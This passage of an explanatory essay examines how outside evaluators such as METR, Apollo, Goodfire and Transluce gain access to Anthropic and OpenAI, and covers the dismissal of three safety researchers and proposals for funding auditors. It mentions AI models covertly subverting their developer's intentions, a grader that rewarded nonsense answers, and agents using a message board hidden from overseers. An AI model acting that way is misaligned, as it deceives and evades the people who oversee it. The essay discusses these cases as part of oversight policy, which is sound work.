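OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed list of monitoring gaps would help an attacker and could end up in a model's training data. But readers can't account for omissions they don't know about. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

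### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

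METR's access at Anthropic grew in stages. For a review of the company's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence is useful, but a reviewer who works by asking questions can easily fail to ask the right one.

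In October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Six METR employees have office space, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

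Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text. These terms are an improvement on the pilot at OpenAI, although even a narrow category can contain the most important evidence, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment showed.

Only the METR team is in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving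 SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic became more open during the talks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* noted concern among researchers that developers could influence reviews by restricting what reviewers publish and controlling their access.

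The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. The same evaluators may work for several competitors, which is why Anthropic withholds its model architecture, though it says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects. Each evaluator a developer admits is another organisation that an intruder could attack. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, and said it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

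Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners come from an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank did not invite them.

The number of people is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell may have an interest in larger audits because security firms sell them, but a simple calculation supports his point. If they did nothing else, six people working 40 hours each could spend ten minutes on each of 1,440 transcripts a week, about 1.4% of the 100,000 that one of Anthropic's monitors flags. They therefore have to choose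 a few questions and follow those closely.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models as they compute answers. OpenAI says it will give them what each assessment needs, which may include model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

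Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. As thezvi reports, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The first claim is about causes, and an evaluator who sees only the finished model would struggle to establish them. In the scoring flaw example, an assessor with the training records could discover that the grader had rewarded long answers that ended in nonsense.

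METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within it. In November, there was only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, but it resembles skilled contract work more than an audit.

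The terms of the pilot, METR's place at Anthropic and Apollo's place at OpenAI compare as follows:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
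| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose the cuts | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute the cuts in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
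| Publication | Broad summary only | No approval needed | Two reports, with a special rule for what staff say |

METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for this kind of work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free use. Reports by the other assessors should state what the developer paid them and whether they hope for more work.

Under the special rule, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that OpenAI will often learn what an employee has told Apollo and may be able to guess which employee it was.

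Many researchers thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement did not meet the September commitment.

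OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

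Both sides have a point. Apollo has far deeper access than an evaluator who questions a model over the internet, but not the access an employee has. Access to training records is probably more useful than office chat for Apollo's first claim. But the approved list could be a serious handicap in finding problems that nobody has asked about. If OpenAI's incident leaders had drawn up such a list in June, they might have left off the team that knew about the agents' message board, because they did not know about the board themselves.

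NDTV reports that METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Private interviews would be the easiest improvement to make to OpenAI's programme. OpenAI could still require assessors to verify what staff tell them before publishing it, and would not need to know who said it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

How freely employees talk to assessors also depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

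Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

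Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied sharing any. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

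OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company's research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they would not discuss individual cases further.

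The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve its ability to monitor models and protect open discussion. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented. This is some evidence about OpenAI's reputation but poor evidence of what happened.

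The accounts may be partly compatible. An employee can break a rule on confidential information, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. To find out whether OpenAI did so, an investigator would need the messages, the policy, and records of how the company treated similar breaches by employees who had not criticised it.

The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is right, because employees have to guess what could get them dismissed. Suppose an engineer thinks that a frank conversation with an assessor adds a 2% chance of losing a job worth $500,000. The conversation costs the engineer an expected $10,000, while almost all the benefit goes to other people. In the formula for reporting a fault, having fewer such conversations reduces what the assessor sees, even if the assessor is still fully willing to report.

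California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for addressing certain safety risks who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act. These recipients do not include outside assessors, even those the company has invited in.

A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by giving its contact people a written list of what they may share and letting them ask for a quick ruling on anything else. If it later suspects a breach, someone outside the contact's reporting line should investigate before any dismissal, and the employee should receive the reasons in writing. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could investigate. Leaks would still have consequences, but an executive embarrassed by an assessment could not decide alone whether someone had leaked.

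### Promises and legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their programmes as voluntary, and neither company's public promise gives an assessor a legal right of entry. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

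The accord matters as a public commitment, because a company that drops its assessors would have to explain why. But "independent assessment" can mean a week with a finished model or a year with every training log, so OpenAI's pilot and Anthropic's top tier could both qualify.

AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in Google's sealed-computer test, has proposed a scale to show such differences. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from an audit with limited time and access to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The highest levels address a weakness in all the arrangements so far. Apollo, for example, can check the training records that OpenAI supplies, but to rule out a hidden training run it would need evidence from a source that OpenAI doesn't control, such as computing or electricity records. If a developer reported its assurance level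 beside each safety claim, readers would be less likely to mistake a brief visit for a full audit.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved before a release. It does not require them to give auditors access, so a developer can comply even if it reports that its outside evaluators did very little.

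Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed to give private overseers an official role. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to seek certification, but if they could choose among competing bodies, they would also have had a reason to pick the most lenient one. Gujarat's experience suggests that the attorney general would need to assign certifiers to developers or re-check the certifiers' work.

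AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct, which would help companies and the public identify bad auditors. But Gujarat's regulator already certified auditors and could strike them off, so a register alone would probably not remove the pressure on auditors to please their clients.

The European Union has gone further in giving power to a public authority. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models in August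 2026, and it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are closer to a bank regulator's than to METR's or Apollo's, because a developer cannot simply end the relationship. But they apply to models on the European market, so the AI Office might have had no occasion to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which an assessor inside the company could have examined. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the Code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined.

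The law can also apply indirectly to voluntary promises. If a court accepts California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, a developer that advertises independent assessments would take a legal risk by quietly restricting them. That would encourage companies to describe their programmes accurately, but it might also lead them to promise less.

### Paying and choosing the assessors

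METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from the developers it evaluates. Donors fund it instead, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the goodwill of the developers it evaluates, as METR and Redwood acknowledged after investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Developers can put pressure on outside overseers because they can withdraw access, narrow it or offer it to someone more lenient. This pressure can also shape reports that cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information, then approved which parts of that information METR could disclose. This arrangement can produce a report that no company would otherwise allow, but each participant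 knows that it can refuse to take part in the next one.

A central fund like Gujarat's would keep companies from paying their assessors directly. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $10 million a year into a pool, and an independent body spent it on assessments at fixed rates. If one assessor cost $1 million a year, including computing, the pool would support 60 assessors, or ten per company. The companies would still provide the money, but none could reward or punish a particular assessor. The companies should not choose the body's directors, because together they would then regain the influence each had given up.

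Random assignment is more difficult because few organisations can currently assess a frontier AI company in depth, whereas 34 to 42 audit firms worked in each year of the Gujarat experiment. If four organisations qualify, each developer has a 25% chance of drawing the strictest in any year, and about a 68% chance of drawing it at least once in four years. That might be enough to make a developer prepare for the strictest assessor. But a newly assigned assessor would spend much of its first year learning the company's systems.

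A compromise would keep the experienced team for two or three years and use the lottery to choose who re-checks its work. Each year, a second organisation would receive the same access and repeat the work behind one major conclusion, without the first team knowing in advance which one. The developer could reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as plans to join a competitor.

Neither a pool nor a lottery gives assessors a right of entry. The Gujarat plants accepted auditors they had not chosen because the state required an audit, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected penalties. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can still leave a voluntary pool. A legislature could make participation a condition of selling the most capable models, but serious harm can happen before any sale, so the duty would have to apply from training and internal use onward.
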